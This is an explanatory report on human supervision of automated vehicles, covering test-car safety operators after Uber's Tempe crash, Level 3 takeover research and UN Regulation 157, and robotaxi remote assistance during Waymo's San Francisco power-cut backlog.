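When testing resumed, Uber's cars had a new camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The delay before the chime matters. By the NTSB's figures, the Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact and had to start braking hard by about two seconds before it. A chime after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, understand and brake, and a chime after four would have been too late.

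The system might have helped more on earlier shifts. Her 26.5-second look would certainly have triggered a report, and if she had used her phone on previous shifts, a supervisor could have stepped in before that night. This works only if supervisors take the time to read the reports and operators accept a camera trained on their faces all day. A camera also can't detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching, but the NTSB did not measure its effect on attention.

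### Giving the watcher something to do

People with too little to do tend to make work for themselves. In the 2013 drone experiment, according to New Atlas, the simulation required a person's input 5 percent of the time, but participants kept busy for 11 percent of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found a larger difference in their follow-up, where the required tasks took 2.1 percent of the time but participants spent 14.6 percent working with the system.

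The follow-up used chimes to try to reproduce the second-best performer's habit of switching attention. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days, with six targets to find in each session. They could talk, read and use laptops. In one session, chimes prompted them to attend to the screen, more often at some times than at others. The chimes produced no significant benefit, and scores were if anything lower with them. Some students were already working with the system when a chime sounded and couldn't understand why they were being prompted.

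These students were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent in the earlier experiment, so there was little distraction for the chimes to reduce. The most distracted student, who was distracted for 31 percent of the session with chimes, scored lower in that session than in the one without them. The session with chimes was his first, so practice may account for the difference. Compared with the group, he did better with the chimes, scoring above average with them and below average without them. One person's results can't settle whether prompts help people whose attention drifts.

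The follow-up gives no support for choosing staff who seldom get bored. Scores on a test of proneness to boredom did not predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score. In the second session, the students gave the screen their full attention 58 percent of the time, down from about 70 percent in the first. Several said they had become familiar with the system and could watch it less and still feel they were doing well. They reached that point after four hours, whereas the Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times.

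Extra activity is most likely to help when it makes the person look where the danger is. Asking an operator to judge how the car handles each junction keeps her eyes on the road. But if she has to look down to enter her answer on a tablet, the tablet could become a distraction, as the planning display did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone study. A spoken log might avoid this, though none of these experiments tested one.

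Developers can also rely less on the watcher to prevent crashes. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests, removed the one-second pause, and let its own system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. When testing resumed, Uber limited its cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. A car at that speed can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45, but such limited testing also exposes the software to far fewer of the situations it is meant to learn from.

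### What safety operators say about the work

CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026) reports that operators of driverless shuttles in Singapore dispute the belief that they "sit there and do nothing". The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes the work in September 2026 of Sherman Seng, 24, a safety operator for the transport company ComfortDelGro. He records when the vehicle brakes abruptly, turns sharply, leaves its hazard lights off at a stop or hesitates over giving way, and engineers use this feedback to improve the software. He must also be ready to take control at any moment, deal with small technical faults, and handle passengers, including a family that objected to a child's booster seat.

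Their description is plausible, and the work may well be more absorbing than it was at Uber. Passengers give the operator more to do and also watch the operator. Sarah Ahmad supervises safety operators at the ride-hailing company Grab, and when her father rode in her shuttle, he was alarmed to see her hands off the wheel. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so after the second crew member left, nobody else was in the car to watch the operator.

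Still, working operators gave these accounts to reporters, and the Tempe operator's account of her attention did not match the records. Seng works from about 8 am to 6:30 pm, though he starts with checks and briefings and gets up to stretch every two hours. Gaze recordings from the shuttles would show much better than interviews whether operators' attention lasts until evening.

Recent incidents are hard to interpret without such recordings. On 5 November 2026, one shuttle appeared to come close to a schoolgirl at a crossing in Punggol, the district where the trials run, and another turned into the path of an approaching vehicle. CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* reports that both shuttles were testing new routes and that the authorities were investigating. Singapore requires a safety operator on board, but it isn't yet clear what either operator saw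 or did. In January, a test shuttle had hit a road divider after its safety officer took manual control, so operators can make mistakes even when they do intervene.

The Singapore operators' duties are also close to the written duties of Uber's operator. Uber had told her to watch for odd behaviour by the car and log it, but that gave her something to do only when such behaviour occurred. Her job description required constant attention, but this did not keep her attentive on a drive when almost nothing happened.

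## Drivers who may look away until the car calls them back

A test-car operator has to watch the road even while the car does all the driving. Some carmakers, however, have sold cars whose drivers may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, a signal that they must resume driving.

Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at once. In a Level 3 car, the automation also monitors the road, and the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) calls this "eyes-off, mind-on" driving. The driver still supervises the car, but by design this is no longer their primary task.

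Hands-free driving differs from systems that let drivers look away until the car calls them back. Mercedes-Benz has announced a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must always be ready to take over (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). United Nations rules classify systems that only assist the driver as Level 2.

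Level 3 drivers in China's trials have to stay fit to drive while doing something else. They may look away from the road but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the seat belt, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*.

The operator of the survey boat never noticed that the sonar had stopped. A takeover request is meant to prevent that kind of failure by having the car detect the problem and alert the driver. The driver still has to respond correctly and in time.

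### From the request to a sound action

Suppose a driver is answering messages on her phone when the car detects that roadworks have closed its lane. She hears a tone, looks up, puts the phone down, takes hold of the wheel and moves her foot to the pedals. She also has to find out which lane is closed and whether anyone is beside or behind her, choose between braking and changing lanes, and do it. Some of these steps overlap.

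Researchers usually reduce all this to one number, takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver intervenes. They commonly count the driver as having intervened once she has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Takeover time therefore measures her first action, which may come before she has understood the scene.

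A driver can get her hands back on the wheel sooner than she can understand the traffic, because the wheel is always in the same place. The other cars have moved since she last looked, and she needs to watch them for a moment to judge their speeds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) suggest that getting the hands and feet ready is largely a reflex. Their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites two experiments in which the time this took hardly changed from one situation to another.

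How long drivers take to act deliberately depends on the scene. Liang and colleagues tabulate the results of a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, who tested younger and older drivers with and without a phone conversation. Averaged over those groups, drivers took over in about 2.6 s in light traffic and 3.5 s in dense traffic. The phone conversation added only about 0.15 s, far less than the denser traffic did.

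A car can hand over control before the driver understands the situation. In the simulator used for *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal immediately switched off the automation and gave the driver control of both steering and speed. In such a car, a startled driver who stamped on the brake would be steering before she had seen the roadworks ahead.

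### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so most of the delay was probably voluntary.

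Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing results from different laboratories.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
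| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The time budget is the time available before the car reaches an obstacle or the limit of what its automation can handle. The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Holding a device slows drivers' response to the car's request much more than looking at something does. An earlier experiment by Zhang and others found that putting a phone down and moving the arms to the wheel took longer than perceiving and thinking about the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where requests can be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative.

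Urgency makes drivers take over faster. They took an average of 2.25 s in highly urgent situations, 3.03 s in moderately urgent ones and 3.95 s when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found a mean takeover time of 1.14 s when drivers had 3 s to take over and 3.04 s when they had 7 s. The drivers with 7 s responded later but still had almost 4 s left to act, compared with less than 2 s for the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to give drivers enough time instead of aiming for a low average takeover time.

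The overall mean may be too low for car owners, because people take over faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time they took over. An owner may not get a first request to take over until months after buying the car. People were another half second faster when they could anticipate the request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came 30 to 60 s after the car began driving itself, and the experimenters had told participants to drop their memory task immediately. A driver forty minutes into a film has much less reason to expect a request.

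Other features of the studies could push the average either way. The averages leave out people who did not respond at all, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may see no need to hurry because they can't get hurt.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers as a sign that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. But the drivers were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so their speed may be due more to that job than to being on real roads.

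### Fast takeovers and good ones

A short takeover time can be a sign of trouble. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments, including one by Gold and colleagues in 2013, in which people with little time or a heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Some factors that don't slow a takeover still make the driving worse afterwards. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of earlier experiments, found that takeover time depends on the time budget, practice, handheld tasks and whether the automation fails without a takeover request. Control after the takeover depended on all of these and on tasks that aren't handheld, the surroundings, trust, fatigue and alcohol. Watching a film hands-free might delay the response by only a fraction of a second but still leave the driver steering worse for a while. Researchers who measured only takeover time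 would therefore underestimate the film's effect.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which drivers rated, after each takeover, whether they had had enough time, how likely an accident had seemed and how satisfied they were with their own performance. The researchers also measured how quickly drivers reacted and looked for what best predicted it. Drivers with better situation awareness switched modes and turned their eyes to the road faster. Spare mental capacity was a better predictor of takeover time, and situation awareness added little to that prediction.

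Awareness did not matter most for the deliberate action, though one might have expected it to. Perhaps drivers who already knew roughly what was around them could respond at once, while those absorbed in another task needed time to shift their attention before they could use what they saw. If so, a display that keeps drivers informed about traffic would get them to look back sooner but wouldn't free the attention that their other task takes up. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a driver who braked far too hard may be satisfied that she avoided a crash.

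### The rules in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads. These roads must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

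The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a stop in the safest place it can reach. At 130 km/h, a car travels 130 / 3.6 = 36.1 m per second, or about 361 m in 10 s. The figures in the table are for a car that keeps that speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally allows.

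| Time since the demand | What happens if the driver does nothing | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, together with a sound or a touch cue, and built-in screens stop showing films or other distractions | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning grows stronger and includes a touch cue | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum-risk manoeuvre begins and the hazard lights come on | 361 m |
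| About 19 s | The car comes to a stop | 524 m |

The car keeps driving itself during the ten seconds, and it may slow down. If it knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there. In the example above, that means at least 524 m ahead.

When something unexpected happens, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may give the driver much less than ten seconds' warning. A car at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead would reach it in 5.5 s. The car therefore has to be able to stop by itself, and braking at about 3.3 m/s² would be enough here. After a severe failure of the car or its automation, the car may begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

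The car must also check that the driver could take over if asked. It issues a transition demand if she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. Otherwise it warns her, and it issues a transition demand after at most 15 s of warning. If a driver loses consciousness just after giving such signs, a system that uses all the time allowed could drive on for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 s before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h that is nearly 2 km. The car still avoids other vehicles during that time, but nobody is available to take over.

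Braking alone does not switch the system off, unlike in the 2026 simulator. To switch it off after a demand to take over, a driver must hold the wheel and also either steer, brake or accelerate, or have her eyes on the road or mirrors or her head turned mainly toward the driving task. This makes it harder for her to take control before she looks, but it can't establish that she has understood what she is looking at.

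The rule about screens has a gap because the car can switch off a film on its own display but can't stop the driver from using a phone, and handheld devices cause the longer delay. The regulation leaves phone use to each country's traffic law.

### Whether a time limit and a safe stop are enough

One side of the dispute holds that drivers may do other things if they have a known amount of time to take back control and the car can stop safely when they don't. An earlier review by Walch and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that 10 s seems to be enough time, though drivers and situations vary. The safe stop condition comes from the UN regulation. The international motoring federation FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automation is driving. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA also warns against underestimating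 the demands on people who must supervise such systems.

Critics reply that average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail, so some drivers need far longer than the mean. In one 2018 experiment they tabulate, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If their times followed a normal distribution, about one takeover in a thousand would last more than 10 s. With a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail, the same mean and standard deviation would put about one in 84 beyond 10 s. These drivers were under little time pressure and might have been quicker after a stronger warning at 4 s, so these estimates mainly show how much the shape of the distribution matters.

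Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when they have much too much. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of people who had slept in a simulated car, gave drivers a 30-second countdown. To give that much warning at 130 km/h, a car would have to foresee the trouble from more than a kilometre away.

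Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget separately for each takeover by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. This is sensible for planned events, where the car can time its request. But it can't create extra time when something falls off a lorry ahead, and an unusually slow response may be hard to predict.

If the car can stop itself safely, a driver who is slow to take over usually causes a delay instead of a crash. But a stationary car on a motorway endangers the people behind it, so the regulation requires cars that drive themselves above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes while coming to a stop. The car may still stop in its own lane if moving over would be more dangerous.

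A more serious objection is that a car may fail to recognise when it needs the driver, even though the regulation requires it to recognise every such situation. Uber's system in Tempe detected the pedestrian early but didn't recognise that it needed help. A driver who is allowed to read gets no warning of a failure like this, so no time budget can help her.

Suppose a fleet of cars needs its drivers to take over 1,000 times and detects 990 of those occasions. If one driver in 84 responds too slowly, about 12 cars stop on the road. On the other 10 occasions, the cars issue no request. Faster takeovers could reduce the 12 stops but not the 10 silent failures, which are likely to be more dangerous. The figures are invented, apart from the one in 84. Settling the dispute requires knowing how often real cars fail silently.

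Newer UN rules may help to supply that number. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform once they are on the road and to report the results (UN News, 2026).

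A driver who responds slowly also faces a legal problem. Under rules adopted in China in June 2025, the carmaker bears the main responsibility for an accident while a Level 3 system is driving, unless the driver fails to respond to a request to take over. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* asks how a driver could prove that the system failed when the carmaker stores and analyses the records. UN Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. With those records, an investigator could tell whether the request or the response came too late.

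### Eyes-off cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW offered Level 3 systems in Europe, then dropped them from their updated models. By late 2026, ordinary buyers in Europe, the United States or China apparently could not order any new eyes-off car.

| System | Conditions of use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | German motorways, finally up to 95 km/h, and parts of California and Nevada up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Absent from the renewed S-Class and EQS |
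| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Approved German motorways, up to 60 km/h in slow traffic | Withdrawn in mid-2026 |
| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive | Never reached the market | Shelved |
| Changan and Arcfox sedans | Set roads in Chongqing up to 50 km/h and in Beijing up to 80 km/h | Official pilot |

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company's technical chief, Jörg Burzer, has since admitted that the system came too early and was too limited to be of much use to customers. The company had also cited weak demand and high production costs. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year for a system they could use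 only in clear daylight. Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser sensors.

BMW sold its Level 3 system from 2024 to mid-2026. According to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*, development chief Joachim Post said too few customers wanted it and not everyone would pay for the extra sensors and safety equipment. A Level 3 car needs this equipment because it can't rely on the driver to take over the instant something breaks. Drive Pilot, for example, had backup steering, brakes and power. According to DonanımHaber's *Mercedes’in ardından BMW de Level 3 otonom sürüşten vazgeçiyor*, the BMW option cost €6,000, and the company was expected to charge about €1,450 for the Level 2 package that replaced it.

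Drivers got little free time for the price. A driver who spent 20 minutes a week in suitable traffic jams would gain about 87 hours over five years, at roughly €69 an hour. The analysis firm Mobility Global attributed the wider retreat to narrow conditions of use, high cost and infrequent use, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). Stellantis shelved its system over cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand.

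None of these companies attributed its withdrawal to drivers taking over badly, so the withdrawals are weak evidence about whether takeovers are safe. But they change what the driver has to do. BMW's replacement works at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the old limit, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. She can no longer do something else while the car drives, and people find it hard to keep watching when they have very little to do.

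China is moving the other way, though more slowly than its first approvals suggested. In December 2025 the government approved the Changan and Arcfox models for public roads. But only the trial's operators could drive them and ordinary consumers could not buy one, a Changan manager said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* (February 2026). In November Guangdong province was still urging carmakers to apply for Level 3 approval and road trials, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026).

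Other companies are still testing. Volkswagen began road tests in Hefei in October and wants its system ready by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h. Starting in July 2027, China's first national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars will require them to drive as safely as an attentive, skilled person, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*.

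Mercedes-Benz is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date for it. Burzer sees the next big step as Level 4, at which the car needs no supervision from its driver within set conditions. He doesn't expect Level 4 in the company's private cars until after 2030.

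## Robotaxi staff who answer when a car asks

A robotaxi has no driver on board to answer a takeover request. When its software cannot choose an action with confidence, the car sends a question to an agent, who may be in another country. The agent sends back advice while the car continues to drive itself, an arrangement engineers call remote assistance. These agents have no other job, such as looking after a ward or a farm, but they serve a whole fleet and must divide their attention among all the cars that need help at the same time.

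In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about this work to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The senator's office published it in one file with the other six replies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the most figures.

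### From a doubtful scene to an answer

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that may have parked or may only be waiting to turn. According to Waymo's letter, the software sends a request if more context might help, even when its confidence is high enough to proceed alone. The system passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Meanwhile the car keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves it before the agent answers.

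If it hasn't, the agent might suggest a path around the lorry. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it. Afterwards, the agent returns to a general pool and waits for a request from another car.

The other companies describe similar arrangements. Agents at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, receive images and audio from the car and can check its planned next move. In Motional's example, the car stops first and sends a plan to the agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked pickup area.

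Waymo's agents respond when a car requests help rather than watching for problems, so lapses of attention matter less than they did for Uber's test-car operator. But an agent has to make sense of each scene from scratch. The plant operators Bainbridge described took many minutes to do this, while Waymo's average exchange takes “a matter of seconds”, including the time to send the data, study the scene and reply. This is feasible because the questions are narrow. A person can often tell from a brief look whether a lorry has parked, though an agent who has just joined may not know what happened a minute earlier.

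### Advice and remote driving

The companies say their agents advise the cars and do not drive them. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), head of operations Ryan McNamara rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers actively monitor a flight from beginning to end. His agents respond only to specific requests, and the car may ignore their advice.

Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to Tesla's letter, they may take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can do this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla wants to be able to move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or one of its own field staff to reach it.

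Delay matters far more in remote driving, because a driver who steers by an old picture corrects for a position the car has already left. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's 2026 report on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 4 m at 30 mph and 1.3 m at 10 mph. Tesla's speed limit therefore removes much of the danger, though a car that travels 1.3 m can still hit someone standing close to the bumper.

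Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used it outside training. An agent who decides when a car moves and at what angle is doing something very close to remote driving, though Waymo does not call it that.

The table combines the letters with answers that the companies later gave to Markey's staff.

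| Company | Where the agents work | One-way delay | May agents drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No |
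| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office objects to Waymo's Philippine centres partly because of their longer delay. The extra tenth of a second matters little when staff are giving advice. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 m in a tenth of a second but 67 m in five seconds, so advice goes out of date mainly because people need time to think.

The objection about driving licences is stronger. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a Philippine licence and trains them in the road rules of the places they serve, but they may still have to apply a traffic rule that works differently at home. The other companies generally require a US licence. According to Senator Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. In his report, Markey asks whether that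 agent held a US licence and whether they had been looking at outdated images.

Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it detects, but it is much less able to check an agent's answer to a question of fact, because it asked when it was unsure of the answer. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that for the foreseeable future people will have “a role to play in the behaviour of the vehicles”, and therefore in safety, according to The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. The school bus incident supports him, because the agent apparently gave the car a wrong answer that led it to pass the bus, even though the agent wasn't steering.

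### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would have had about 57 cars. Waymo may have hired more agents, or it may have needed fewer per car, since it told Markey that requests per mile had fallen and that it expected them to keep falling.

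Human Progress contrasts Waymo's ratio of remote operators to vehicles with China's, where regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. It argues that Waymo's ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

The ratio limits how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride can get at most about 106 s of an agent's time, even with no pauses between requests. People therefore can't be driving these cars remotely for most of a trip, but they could still give three answers of 30 s on every ride, or ten answers of 10 s. The staffing figures are consistent with cars that need advice that often and with much more independent cars that need it once a month.

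Markey asked how often the cars need remote help, and all seven companies declined to say. Waymo also withheld its record of incidents involving remote assistance and its internal policies, including its planned ratio of agents to vehicles. It said that competitors could learn about its engineering progress from such data. May Mobility replied that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. It also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This means its cars got better at getting around obstacles relative to other problems, but they may not need help less often overall.

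Mary “Missy” Cummings, who led the drone experiments described earlier and is now at George Mason University, thinks the companies have another incentive to hide the work. In remarks quoted by Futurism, she said it would reveal “how not-capable these systems really are”. If people knew how often agents stepped in, she added, they would realise how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

Waymo can reasonably object that a raw count of requests makes its cars look more dependent than they are, if they ask even when they could proceed and usually resolve the question before anyone replies. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. The companies withheld that figure too, although it would exclude requests that changed nothing.

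### When requests arrive together

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes an agent 30 s. This creates 90,000 s, or 25 hours, of work every hour, so an average of 25 agents are busy. With 70 on duty, the company seems to have plenty to spare.

Suppose an event affecting the whole fleet quadruples the requests to 12,000 an hour. The company would need 100 agents. Seventy can answer only 8,400 requests an hour, so the queue at first grows by 3,600 cars an hour, or one every second. If waiting cars stand still and send no further requests, the queue levels off at about 900 cars, because the remaining 2,100 send 8,400 requests an hour, as many as the agents can answer. Each request then takes a little over six minutes to resolve instead of 30 s, and three in ten cars are standing in the road at any moment.

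Cars in the same city share its streets, traffic lights and mobile networks, and they run the same software, so a scene that one car can't handle will probably cause trouble for the next. The average of 25 agents needed at any moment doesn't show this clustering. If the cars got into difficulty independently, the number of agents needed would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of √25 = 5, and seventy agents would practically always be enough.

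If 1,000 of the cars send a request within the same minute and staff answer 140 a minute, the last car waits about seven minutes. Those requests add only 1.4 percent to the day's usual 72,000, so a manager looking at daily totals might not notice the surge. Fan-out also fails to account for surges, because it is calculated as if the robots needed help in turn.

Answers may also take longer in an emergency. If requests quadrupled and each answer took twice as long, the company would need 200 agents. At Waymo, only a US-based Event Response Team handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States, so at most about half of them can do this work.

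In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. Robotaxis can block one another, so agents may have to free them in a particular order. An agent who takes the oldest request first may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front moves.

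Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are as they work and, if necessary, will activate extra staff, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Withdrawing cars works best early, because a car that is already stuck can't simply drive back to the depot.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That is half the fleet Waymo reported for six cities two months later, so the count may include cars that stalled more than once. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car.

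Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes much of the trouble to a surge of requests from its cars. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the fleet grew, the checks became a hazard because many cars, each acting cautiously, could ask at the same time.

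Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an “operational management failure”, because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing assistance at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Suspending service early would have kept the queue of requests shorter. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

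The backlog may be only part of the explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Before Waymo gave its account, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost contact with the agents or rejected their advice. More staff would help with a backlog but not with either of these problems. In an earthquake, all three problems could occur at once, leaving hundreds of stationary cars in the way of rescuers.

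Waymo told Markey that a car which loses contact can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. In San Francisco, many cars instead stopped in traffic lanes and intersections, perhaps because traffic jams left them no room to pull over. Smith argues that what a car does while it waits matters for how regulators classify it. A car that keeps moving safely or gets out of the way while waiting for advice should be called Level 4. Level 3 is arguably the better description if the car merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, because it still depends on a person to deal with the situation.

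Waymo says that its agents respond within seconds on average, but that average could stay low even if many cars waited a long time for an answer one afternoon. The hypothetical fleet sends 504,000 requests in an ordinary week. If 1,500 of them took 20 minutes each to answer, the week's average would rise by less than four seconds. The response time for the slowest one percent of answers during the busiest hour would be much more informative.

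After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about outages so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights while asking staff fewer questions. This shortens the queue of questions but leaves more to the car's judgement. Police directed traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that followed the four-way-stop rule there could have been wrong. Eleven months later, in November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over how they handled manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

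### Emergency crews as unplanned supervisors

When the agents could not keep up, San Francisco's emergency crews moved at least two of the stalled cars themselves, on top of their own urgent work. Other stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation.

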